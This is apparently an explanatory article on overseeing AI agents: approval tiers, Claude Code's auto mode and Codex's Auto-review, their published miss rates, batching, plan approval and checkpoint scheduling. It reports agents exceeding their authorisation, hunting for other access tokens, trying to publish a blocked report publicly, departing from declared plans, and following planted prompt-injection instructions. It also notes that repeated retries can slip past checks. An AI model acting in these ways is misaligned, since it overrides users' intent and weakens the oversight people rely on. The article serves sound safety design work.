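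One remedy is a minimum approval requirement that users cannot switch off. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, the agent must ask before submitting a job even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. But the system also has an "autopilot" level that requires no approval, so the minimum protects only users who cannot select that level.

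Permissions can also be narrower. Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to one person, the software could offer a rule for that recipient alone and keep asking about new ones. It could also allow one-time exceptions and show users how many requests a rule is likely to produce. Codex lists the applications a user has chosen to always allow and lets the user remove them, but this only helps users who check the list. An expiry date would end a permission even if the user forgot about it.

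Users will have less reason to loosen the rules if the software sends fewer unnecessary approval requests. Codex, for instance, runs actions without approval inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and requests approval when an action would reach outside it.

### Tiers for the file store

The company can let the 900 reads and 240 edits run and log them, since the edits are easy to reverse. Reads belong in this tier only if the agent cannot send what it reads outside the company. Otherwise, it could open the salary folder and then send the contents out, causing a leak through actions that each look permissible.

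The agent makes the 58 recoverable deletions without waiting for approval and notifies the employee. Reviewing them one at a time would take 29 minutes of every hour, so the employee reviews them in groups before the undo window closes.

The two permanent deletions wait for individual approval. Five minutes is enough time for the employee to open a file, look for other copies and confirm that the company promised to erase it, so reviewing both deletions would take only ten minutes an hour.

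The company forbids the agent from emptying the holding area, shortening how long deleted files stay there, or changing its own permissions, and enforces this by withholding those rights from the agent's account. The company also keeps the agent out of the folder of current price lists, where a wrong edit could reach a customer before anyone reverses it.

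## Putting an automated check before the person

Approval tiers treat every permanent deletion alike, whether or not anyone wanted that file deleted. An automated check is a program or AI model that can judge each action separately and allow it, block it or escalate it to a person. Unlike a fixed rule, an AI model can compare the proposed action with what the user asked for.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a check of this kind called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped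 and asked the user.

At three requests per 10,000 actions, the file-store employee would get a request about once every three hours, though the real rate would depend on how much the sandbox permits. The queue would no longer be a problem, but the company would have to worry about how often the check is wrong.

### How auto mode judges an action

Anthropic has published more detail about auto mode, the equivalent feature in Claude Code. The engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains the design, and the documentation covers the current version.

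Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, refuse it or require a prompt. It ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as the blanket permissions for Python that many users had written. It then allows most reads, and most edits inside the project folder. A second AI model, currently Claude Sonnet 5 by default, judges most of what remains, mainly shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer.

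This model receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple reads and searches. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could argue that a deletion is safe or that the user had implicitly agreed to it. It also removes tool results, because a file or web page might contain instructions planted by an attacker.

In Anthropic's tests, putting both back made the check worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

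Without tool results, the check often has no information about what a file contains. In the file store, it would receive the instruction to tidy up and a command to delete "Contracts old", but nothing showing that the folder contains the current lease. Claude Code supplies some of this missing information. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project's version history, it looks for such changes and passes the result to the check. The company's software could similarly report when someone last opened each file and how many other copies exist.

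The user has to authorise the action itself, not just the goal behind it. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an approval. "You can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) doesn't clear a block either, because the user has to name the branch. An approval normally covers one action.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user says "don't push", the check blocks pushes until the user lifts the limit. However, the check finds the limit by rereading the conversation, so compaction can remove it. This probably happened to Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a rule that blocks the action.

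### Blocks and what follows them

The default list covers dozens of kinds of action, including irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems and edits to the agent's own permissions. The check also blocks an agent that searches for other access tokens after a login error, which is close to what the PocketOS agent did. It blocks a forced folder deletion if it can't determine which folder the command would delete.

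A user can clear many of these blocks by naming the exact action. But Anthropic designed the check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so the user has to leave auto mode or run that command personally.

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule, and an instruction to find a safer route without trying to get around the refusal. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

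If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Users can't change these limits. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

Without such a limit, an agent could keep trying variations until one got through. If the check misses 17% of dangerous actions and judges each attempt independently, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. For twenty attempts, it is 98%. The real chances are probably lower because the check's verdicts on similar commands will tend to agree.

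In an unattended run, no one is present to take over. In March, Anthropic said that Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. In the current version, the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working. If the check returns no verdict, for example because it times out, Claude Code blocks the action. oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.337* (2026) reports that, since a December 4 release, unattended runs finish with an error code when auto mode can't check an action. A company's scripts can detect that code and alert someone.

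### Published error rates

The check works in two stages. A quick filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the model judges the action again and reasons through it before answering. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
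| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks, but it also releases some actions that the filter had rightly stopped. It can't catch anything the filter let through, since it never examines those actions.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real sessions in which an agent went too far. With only 52 cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but treated weak evidence as consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to force-push.

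Anthropic has since changed the check and the model behind it, so these rates may be out of date. OpenAI's Auto-review, tested on different cases, refused 90.3% of a set of synthetic overeager actions and missed about 10%.

In later tests of auto mode, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about what it was protecting, and the miss rate across all attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Of the attacks Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

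Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of these attacks. The effect of a check is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, against which 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review.

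### Adding a person to the check

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers compares people and the check on the same dangerous commands. The check blocked 937 of them. Anthropic also reports that it blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. Subtraction gives the rest:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
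| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the check or the person could stop a command, together they would stop 937 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. People would have to answer every request to gain those 0.6 percentage points.

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. Commands that get past the check therefore seem to be harder for people to catch too, which makes an inattentive reviewer even less useful as a second check.

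A rested reviewer who sees few requests might do much better. If that person stopped half of the 116, the combined catch rate would be 94.5%. The half is an assumption, because nobody in the study worked under those conditions. Rest alone is unlikely to raise the rate to half, since even the fresher testers refused only about 17%.

The commands in the study were also clearly dangerous, whereas many of the check's misses in real use depend on what the user meant. Users have an advantage there because they know their own intent and the check has to infer it. The study could not measure that advantage because its testers had no project of their own.

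Auto mode doesn't normally show anyone the actions that the check allows, so even a good reviewer has little chance to stop them. A person mostly sees the actions it has blocked, and can make things worse by approving them. The testers approved 85% of the dangerous commands that the check would have blocked. They didn't know that a check had flagged the commands, and a warning might have made them more careful. Still, the safety of returning to manual approval after three blocks depends on the judgment of the person approving.

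To catch what the automated check misses, a company has to choose in advance some actions that a person will review whatever the check decides. Claude Code allows this through rules that always prompt for approval, even in auto mode.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data for training and analysis. An AI model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

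Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. A gap remained at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode was still a preview, so the people who used it had chosen to. Those who stayed with manual approval may have done so because they worked on live systems, where severe harm is easier to cause. They may also have been more cautious, which would bias the comparison the other way.

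The way Anthropic selected sessions could also create a gap between the modes. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and 24 in each did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 auto-mode sessions and 381 manual ones, the share of flagged sessions that did serious harm would be 2.4% in auto mode and 6.3% in manual mode, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. The systems might flag auto-mode sessions more often because those sessions run longer. Anthropic's result fits the tester study, but it can't show how much harm auto mode prevents.

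### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode on March 24, 2026, as a research preview for its Team plan, and opened it to all Claude Code users on July 10, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On August 7 it announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. People who had already chosen another starting mode kept it.

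Business customers followed in September. According to Anthropic's change log, auto mode became the starting mode on September 25 for people who reach Claude through other cloud providers, and on September 28 for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. In late October the company began extending the default to most of its other Claude apps. Organisations with a special configuration for US health data still start in manual mode, as do unattended runs, which refuse anything that needs approval unless someone has set them up otherwise.

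Since September 23, if the agent tries to delete something critical, such as a user's whole home folder, Claude Code asks the user and refuses after two minutes without a reply. Since November 6, for certain auto mode users who turn off usage reporting, Claude Code also asks the user or refuses if Anthropic's server can't check an action. Previously, it fell back on a check run from the user's own computer.

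### When asking less is safer

A check that escalates only some actions can be safer than one that escalates them all, at least in theory. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far, and r(ℓ) is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action at that point. C is the reviewer's capacity, s is the reliability lost with each request beyond that capacity, and r_min is the lowest possible reliability. Turan sets s to 0.02 and r_min to 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is certain to stop a dangerous action in the first 25 requests, but has a 60% chance at the 45th and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

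Turan applied this to 125 coding actions that an automated check had scored for risk. The check escalates every action that scores above a threshold and allows the rest. A dangerous action gets through if it scores too low to be escalated or if the tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the threshold makes the first mistake less likely but the second more likely.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
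|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the table only shows what would happen if reviewers tired this way. Turan also assumed, generously, that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. Turan labeled two-thirds of the 125 actions dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work.

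Other people might have labelled the actions differently. When Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the pragmatic one called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one only 45. So a check's measured catch rate depends on whose labels it is compared with.

The testers' catch rates can be used to estimate roughly how escalating fewer deletions might affect the file store. An employee who reviews all 480 deletions a day catches about 0.5 of the eight wrong ones. Suppose a check escalates only the 48 most suspicious deletions, and the employee therefore keeps the fresher testers' catch rate of 17% all day. If those 48 include six of the eight wrong deletions, the employee catches about 1.0 a day, twice as many as before. If they include three, the employee catches about 0.5, the same as when reviewing everything. If the check picked deletions at random,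 the 48 would include 0.8 wrong ones on average, and the employee would catch 0.14.

Escalating less is therefore safer only if the check is good at choosing what to escalate. A limit on escalation also offers some protection against people who try to wear a reviewer down by raising the number of requests.

### Replacing approval or redesigning the job

Anthropic argues for replacing routine approval with an automated check because people who face many requests already review them poorly, whereas the check blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long a session lasted. The check also lets an agent work for hours without interruption, which gives users less reason to turn off every safeguard.

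*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) starts from the same problem but argues for redesigning the work so that people can oversee it. It draws on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less ready they are to step in when it fails. The paper also warns of a feedback loop. If developers treat a tired user's approvals as evidence of good work and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without thinking.

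Under their proposals, reviewers might record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or choose between several options instead of answering yes or no. Employers would provide breaks and rotation, have reviewers do some of the work without AI to keep up their skills, and stop rewarding them for how much they approve.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show that they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions within a long plan that is already under way. They accept that better explanations and logs are necessary, but argue that these won't solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong, can create misplaced trust and can't relieve someone who has been approving requests all day.

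Their paper assembles evidence from many fields, including aviation, medicine and essay writing with chatbots, but it does not test the proposed package on people who approve agent actions. Anthropic has measured its alternative, auto mode, but mostly against manual approval as people do it now. Nobody has compared auto mode with a well-designed reviewing job, so the results don't show which approach is better.

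Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks, but only for properties that need no judgement, and they would leave the rest to people. Auto mode must also judge whether a vague request covers a drastic action, and most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from that judgement. A person who gets only those cases would have time to think about them. But Bainbridge's point still applies, because someone who answers three requests a day may no longer know enough about the agent's work to answer them well.

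Willison accepts that constant approval does not keep people safe and that auto mode is the better option. But he objects that auto mode would still have allowed 11% of dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. In his example of what might get through, project instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running its tests. The command looks routine, but the package it uses secretly sends out the user's data. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that less depends on human or automated judgement.

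Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves rather than rely on auto mode. In its March article, it concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

The file store's two permanent deletions an hour are in that category, so the employee should see both even if the check allows them. About 1.3 of these deletions a week are wrong. If the check had enough information about each file to stop 83% of the wrong ones, the company would lose a needed file every four or five weeks. If the employee also had five minutes for each file and caught half of what the check missed, the company would lose a needed file about every nine weeks.

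## Approving plans and batches

Letting one decision cover several actions also reduces interruptions. A person can approve the agent's plan before work starts, approve a batch of similar pending actions, or confirm the agent's progress at checkpoints, where it stops and waits. The file-store employee might approve a plan to clear last year's project folders, go through a list of 29 deletions, or check each department's folder when the agent finishes it.

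*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that most products that ask for approval still ask about one action at a time. The survey covers 59 papers and 21 products up to April 2026, and five of the papers and 15 of the products include approval during a run. Its only example of batching is IsolateGPT, a research system. Its examples of plan approval are ACE, also a research system, and Devin, a commercial coding agent that asks people to approve its plan and later its finished code.

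### What a plan reveals and leaves out

A plan lets the reviewer judge the goal, order and scope of the work together. A reviewer who sees requests one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

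In one study, 80 people judged 12 requests each. Those who saw a short description of the next action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's original instruction, the earlier steps and a statement of their combined effect approved 24%. A third group, which saw the same facts in a plain chronological log, approved 33%, so most of the improvement came from having more facts. The difference between the second and third groups could be due to chance.

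A plan approved at the start would not have exposed the invoice leak, because the agent went wrong only after it read the vendor's note. Plans also leave out details that decide whether an action is safe. The file-store employee who reads "Remove duplicate contracts" cannot tell how the agent recognises a duplicate or which copy it will keep.

People can also approve a bad plan because it sounds sensible. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with a simulated assistant on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. Involving people in planning and execution helped repair imperfect plans, but it made plans worse in some tasks. It also didn't make people's trust better match how well the assistant had done. The researchers suggest that plausible but wrong plans misled participants.

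Even a good plan may not describe what the agent goes on to do. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three open-weight models write plans but didn't require the models to follow them. The agents carried out all the planned steps in order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the type of task. They followed longer plans less often. On real software faults, the model Qwen3.6 followed 22% of its plans with four or five steps and 6% of those with eight to ten.

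Many of those departures were probably harmless, and larger models may follow their plans better. But the test allowed any number of extra actions between the planned steps. An agent that followed its plan and also deleted an unrelated folder would have passed, even though a reviewer would want to prevent that kind of deletion.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent under eight settings. The standard plan told the agent to find a fault, reproduce it, fix it and test the fix, while other settings altered that plan or left it out. How closely the agent followed the standard plan varied with the underlying model. With GPT-5 mini, it usually skipped reproducing the fault. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced the violations, but nothing forced the agent to comply, because the plan was only text in the model's input. An instruction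 to ask before deleting has the same weakness.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. They found four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Developers rarely watched the agent work, and one said of it, "I don't care what it does in between." When reviewing, several treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, which saved them from reading all of its code.

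An approved plan should leave the approval tiers and automated checks in force. Software can also enforce the parts of a plan that it can measure. If the employee approves removing about 200 duplicates from two folders, the software can block deletions anywhere else and stop the agent after 200 deletions. A permanent deletion would still need an approval that names the exact file.

### Why people reject more plans

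Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of single permission requests, and suggests that people scrutinise plans more. That may be right, since a plan arrives when users are already thinking about the task, and no work is lost if they reject it.

The gap could also arise even if users don't read plans more closely, because a plan contains many choices and a user can object to any of them. Suppose a plan contains 16 independent choices and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the same as for a single request. The chance of at least one objection is then 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%.

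Users may also reject a safe plan because they want a different approach. In interviews with Dhanorkar and colleagues, developers described going back and forth with the agent over a plan, for instance asking why it needed two classes in the code. If a user rejects two drafts and accepts the third, that task adds two rejections to the count, though both rejected drafts may have been safe. To learn whether users catch dangerous steps, researchers would have to plant some in plans and count how many reviewers object.

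### When to check progress

At a checkpoint, the reviewer sees the agent's actual results, including what it did after the plan stopped being useful. The reviewer can't prevent actions taken between checkpoints because they see them only afterward. More frequent checkpoints take more of the reviewer's time but give the agent less time to build on a mistake.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate the best compromise. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, including planning a trip and editing an image. Seven disliked checking only at the end. Most dealt with errors in the same cycle:

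1. Confirm: compare the current result with what they wanted.
2. Diagnose: if it is wrong, go through the steps in order to find the first mistake.
3. Correct: tell the agent what to do differently.
4. Redo: wait while the agent repeats the work from the faulty step onwards.

The model turns this cycle into an expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. If every step takes the same time to check or redo, the expected time to finish the task is:

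T(i, j) = c + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ q(m) × [(m − i) × d + f + (j − m + 1) × r + V(m − 1)]

Here c is the time to confirm a result, d the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, f the time to explain a correction and r the time the agent needs to redo one step. P(i, j) is the probability that steps i + 1 to j are all correct. The sum runs over m from i + 1 to j, and q(m) is the probability that the first mistake is at step m. V(j) is the expected time from step j onwards if the user chooses the best remaining checkpoints, and is zero after the last step.

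The first term is the time the user spends on the check, whether it passes or fails. The second applies when the check passes and the work continues from step j. The third applies when the check fails. The user then inspects the steps up to the mistake, explains the correction, waits for the agent to redo the work and continues from the last correct step. Zhou and colleagues drop f when choosing checkpoints, because someone has to correct every error wherever the checks fall. The formula leaves out the time the agent takes to run each step for the first time, which is also the same under every schedule.

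The value of each checkpoint depends on the best choices after it, so the calculation starts at the end and works backwards. In the researchers' five-step example, the steps succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and confirming, inspecting and redoing each take one unit of time. Once the user has verified step 4, the only checkpoint left is after step 5. It costs one unit, and there is a 15% chance of a mistake, which costs one unit to inspect, one to redo and then another check:

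V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), so V(4) = 1.3/0.85 = 1.53

After step 3, the user can check after step 4 or wait until step 5. Waiting costs:

V(3) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + V(3)) + 0.85 × 0.15 × (2 + 1 + V(4)) = 2.39

The first bracket is for a mistake at step 4, which forces the agent to redo two steps, and the second is for a mistake at step 5. Checking after step 4 would give a higher figure, 3.06, so waiting is better. The same calculation for earlier starting points gives the rest of this table. The table assumes that the user keeps the same checkpoint if the first unverified step turns out to be wrong.

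| Last verified step | Check after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | After step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | – | – | – | 1.53 |
| 3 | – | – | – | 3.06 | 2.39 |
| 2 | – | – | 3.72 | 3.55 | 3.22 |
| 1 | – | 5.50 | 5.48 | 5.90 | 6.14 |
| None | 7.77 | 7.51 | 8.00 | 8.81 | 9.49 |

The lowest figure in each row marks the best next checkpoint. At the start, the best checkpoint is after step 2, because the first two steps are the least reliable. If that check passes, the user next checks at the end. If it shows that step 1 was right and step 2 wrong, the next check should come after step 3, though checking after step 2 again is almost as good. The whole task takes an expected 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for a check after every step and 9.7 for checks only at the end.

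In simulations, Zhou and colleagues also tried placing checkpoints at random. The best random schedules had about as many checks as the calculated schedule and took only slightly longer. A company that cannot estimate the reliability of every step may therefore get most of the benefit by choosing a reasonable number of checks.

### The test with 48 people

The researchers tested the model on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the calculated intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) said they preferred them.

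Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and by 2% when it made it in the middle, but added 4.5% when the mistake came late. Each check was also 38% quicker on average, since people had to consider only the most recent steps.

Every run in this comparison contained a mistake. At the success rates the researchers assumed for each step, about a third of runs would contain none, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs. The average saving in practice would therefore probably be smaller.

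### What the model leaves out

The researchers assume in their model that a check always reveals any mistake, but in their preliminary study, people missed an error in five of 40 trials. An error missed at a checkpoint is especially likely to go uncorrected, because the user treats everything before that point as verified and does not check it again.

The formula also assumes that verified steps stay correct. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review all the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of it. One developer could not correct an agent by redirecting it partway through, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. In such cases, a failed check takes more work to fix than the formula predicts.

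The model minimises time and assumes that the agent can redo any step, which is its most serious limit for risky work. Suppose step 4 of the example permanently deletes a folder. The model's best schedule has checks after steps 2 and 5, so a mistake at step 3 could make the agent delete the wrong folder before anyone checked. An irreversible step needs a check before it, even if the model's schedule doesn't include one. At that check, the person has to see the proposed deletion as well as the work so far.

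This protection can add little time. If the company requires a check after step 3 and keeps the model's other assumptions, the best schedule is to check after steps 1, 3 and 5, and the expected time rises from 7.5 units to 7.8. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions should include factors besides time, such as money and risk, and mandatory checks for high-stakes actions.

Mandatory checks matter more as agents improve. In the researchers' simulation of a 16-step task, the model's schedule has a check after nearly every step when each step succeeds 70% of the time or less. At 99%, it has a single check at the end, although about 15% of runs would still contain a mistake. Checks are also further apart when the agent can redo work quickly. A fast and reliable agent would therefore get very few checks under this model, even if one of its rare mistakes could destroy the only copy of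 a contract.

A simpler trigger for review is a set number of actions or minutes. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), the agent looks for ambiguities before carrying out a plan. At the end of a response, it reviews its results if it has made ten tool calls or worked for five minutes, among other triggers. It asks the user about consequential choices it cannot settle. For the file store, a human check would work better at the end of each folder than at these thresholds, because the employee can then judge a finished result. The agent there makes ten calls in 30 seconds, so a check after every ten would mean 120 checks an hour and take all of the employee's time.

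### Rules for batches

A batch lets the reviewer compare similar actions and spot the odd one out, such as a signed contract in a list of drafts. But the reviewer can also approve a file without opening it, because one button approves the whole batch.

People can approve actions together only if the agent keeps working while some of them wait. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes software that saves each pending action with its details, lets the agent turn to other tasks, and resumes the action when the answer arrives. A file can change during the wait, so the software should remove an action from the batch if someone has edited its file since the request.

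Each batch should contain one kind of action, done for one reason. Deleting a file because an identical copy exists requires a different judgement from deleting one because nobody has opened it for three years. If a batch mixes the two, the reviewer has to keep switching between those judgements. If it also includes a change to who can read a folder, the reviewer may not notice that this action isn't a deletion.

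A batch awaiting approval should list the exceptions first, because people who search for rare targets tend to stop early and can easily miss an unusual item at the bottom of a long list. In the file store, the exceptions might be files that someone opened recently, files with no other copy and files whose names contain "contract" or "lease".

The reviewer must also be able to remove single items. Otherwise, a reviewer who doubts one file in a batch of 29 must either refuse 28 good deletions or approve one that may be bad, and a busy reviewer may well approve the whole batch. When the reviewer removes some items, the software must carry out both parts of the decision. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) treats these as separate duties, stopping the work that a person refused and completing the work that the person approved. Its examples of failure are a workflow that submits a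 rejected spacecraft command, and an agent that carries out one of two approved cancellations and then asks for approval again. If the employee removes three files from a batch of 29, the company should confirm that those three still exist and that the other 26 were deleted.

Batches need a size limit because the chance that every item is right falls quickly as the batch grows. If each item is right with probability a, independently of the others, all n items in a batch are right with probability aⁿ. At 95% accuracy per item, a batch of 10 is entirely right 60% of the time and a batch of 20 only 36%. The limit should count affected files rather than commands, since one command can delete thousands of files. The agent can also run an approved batch slowly enough for someone to stop it.

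### Two batches an hour

The company can group the file store's 58 recoverable deletions an hour into half-hourly batches of 29. The agent has already made these deletions, so the software restores any file the employee removes from a batch.

At 95% accuracy, only 23% of these batches would be wholly correct. The file-store agent gets one deletion in 60 wrong, so about 61% of its batches would be. Over an eight-hour day, about six of the 16 batches contain at least one file that the company needs. The employee should expect to find mistakes regularly, and a long run of batches approved without changes would be a reason to worry.

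Batching saves no time if the employee still opens every file, which takes 29 minutes of each hour. Suppose instead that the software lists five exceptions in each batch, and the employee opens those and three of the other 24 files, chosen at random. At 30 seconds a file, that takes four minutes a batch, or eight minutes an hour. Reviewing the two permanent deletions takes another ten minutes, for a total of 18 minutes an hour.

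The random sample is good at finding faults that affect many files. If a bad rule makes eight of the 24 ordinary deletions wrong, a sample of three will include at least one of them 72% of the time. If only one deletion is wrong, the sample will include it just 12.5% of the time, so reviewers have to rely mainly on the list of exceptions to find isolated mistakes.

If that list contains two-thirds of the wrong deletions, the employee opens about 71% of them. If the software picked the exceptions at random, the employee would open 28%. The employee may still miss the mistake after opening a file, but is much more likely to recognise it than from the file's name alone. Files that nobody opens can still be recovered until the undo window closes.

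## What an approval request must show and authorise

The employee has five minutes for each permanent deletion, but that time is wasted if the request leaves out what they need to know. Suppose an agent asks to run `python3 setup.py`, a common way to install software. The command runs whatever code is in `setup.py`, so anyone who approves it without reading the file doesn't know what they are authorising. Even reading the file may not be enough, because the script can start other programs whose code isn't available.

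*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Problems with human review were a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on files. Some reports fall into both groups.

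Model mistakes contributed to 168 reports and failures in the surrounding software contributed to 218, so bad requests are a minority of the problem. Most reports are GitHub issues, which people file only when they notice something wrong, so we can't infer from these counts how common each cause is in everyday use.

A request can also be much harder to understand than the change it proposes. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a single file. Codex requested permission to run a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. Codex also offered to stop asking before running `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the user can edit.

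The paper proposes YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a staging area and takes a snapshot after each command. The agent gets a list of the files each command changed and can return to an earlier snapshot. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and decides whether to make them final. The agent cannot finalise them itself. Staging can't undo a command that reads a password, so YoloFS can also ask for permission before a command opens a sensitive file. That request names the file and the operation.

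The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code did the damage in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but they stayed in the staging area, where a user could still reject them. No users took part, so the test did not measure how often they would reject such changes.

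### What reviewers look for

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, nearly half said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 32% said they check which file the request names. The figure for careful reading may be too high, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

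Their answers about what makes them cautious are more useful for designing a request. About 77% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Two-thirds are less willing to allow an action that doesn't fit the task. One interviewee responds to a deletion request by asking, "why do you want to delete this?" These reviewers want to know how the action relates to their instructions and what could go wrong, which is rarely clear from a bare command.

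Adding everything the agent knows to the request would not solve this. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, yet 58% wanted permanent logs. These answers are compatible because people can search a log when they have a question, but they have to answer a request before work can continue. Salerno and colleagues recommend making the important actions easier to find and stating in the request whether the user can undo them, but they tested neither change.

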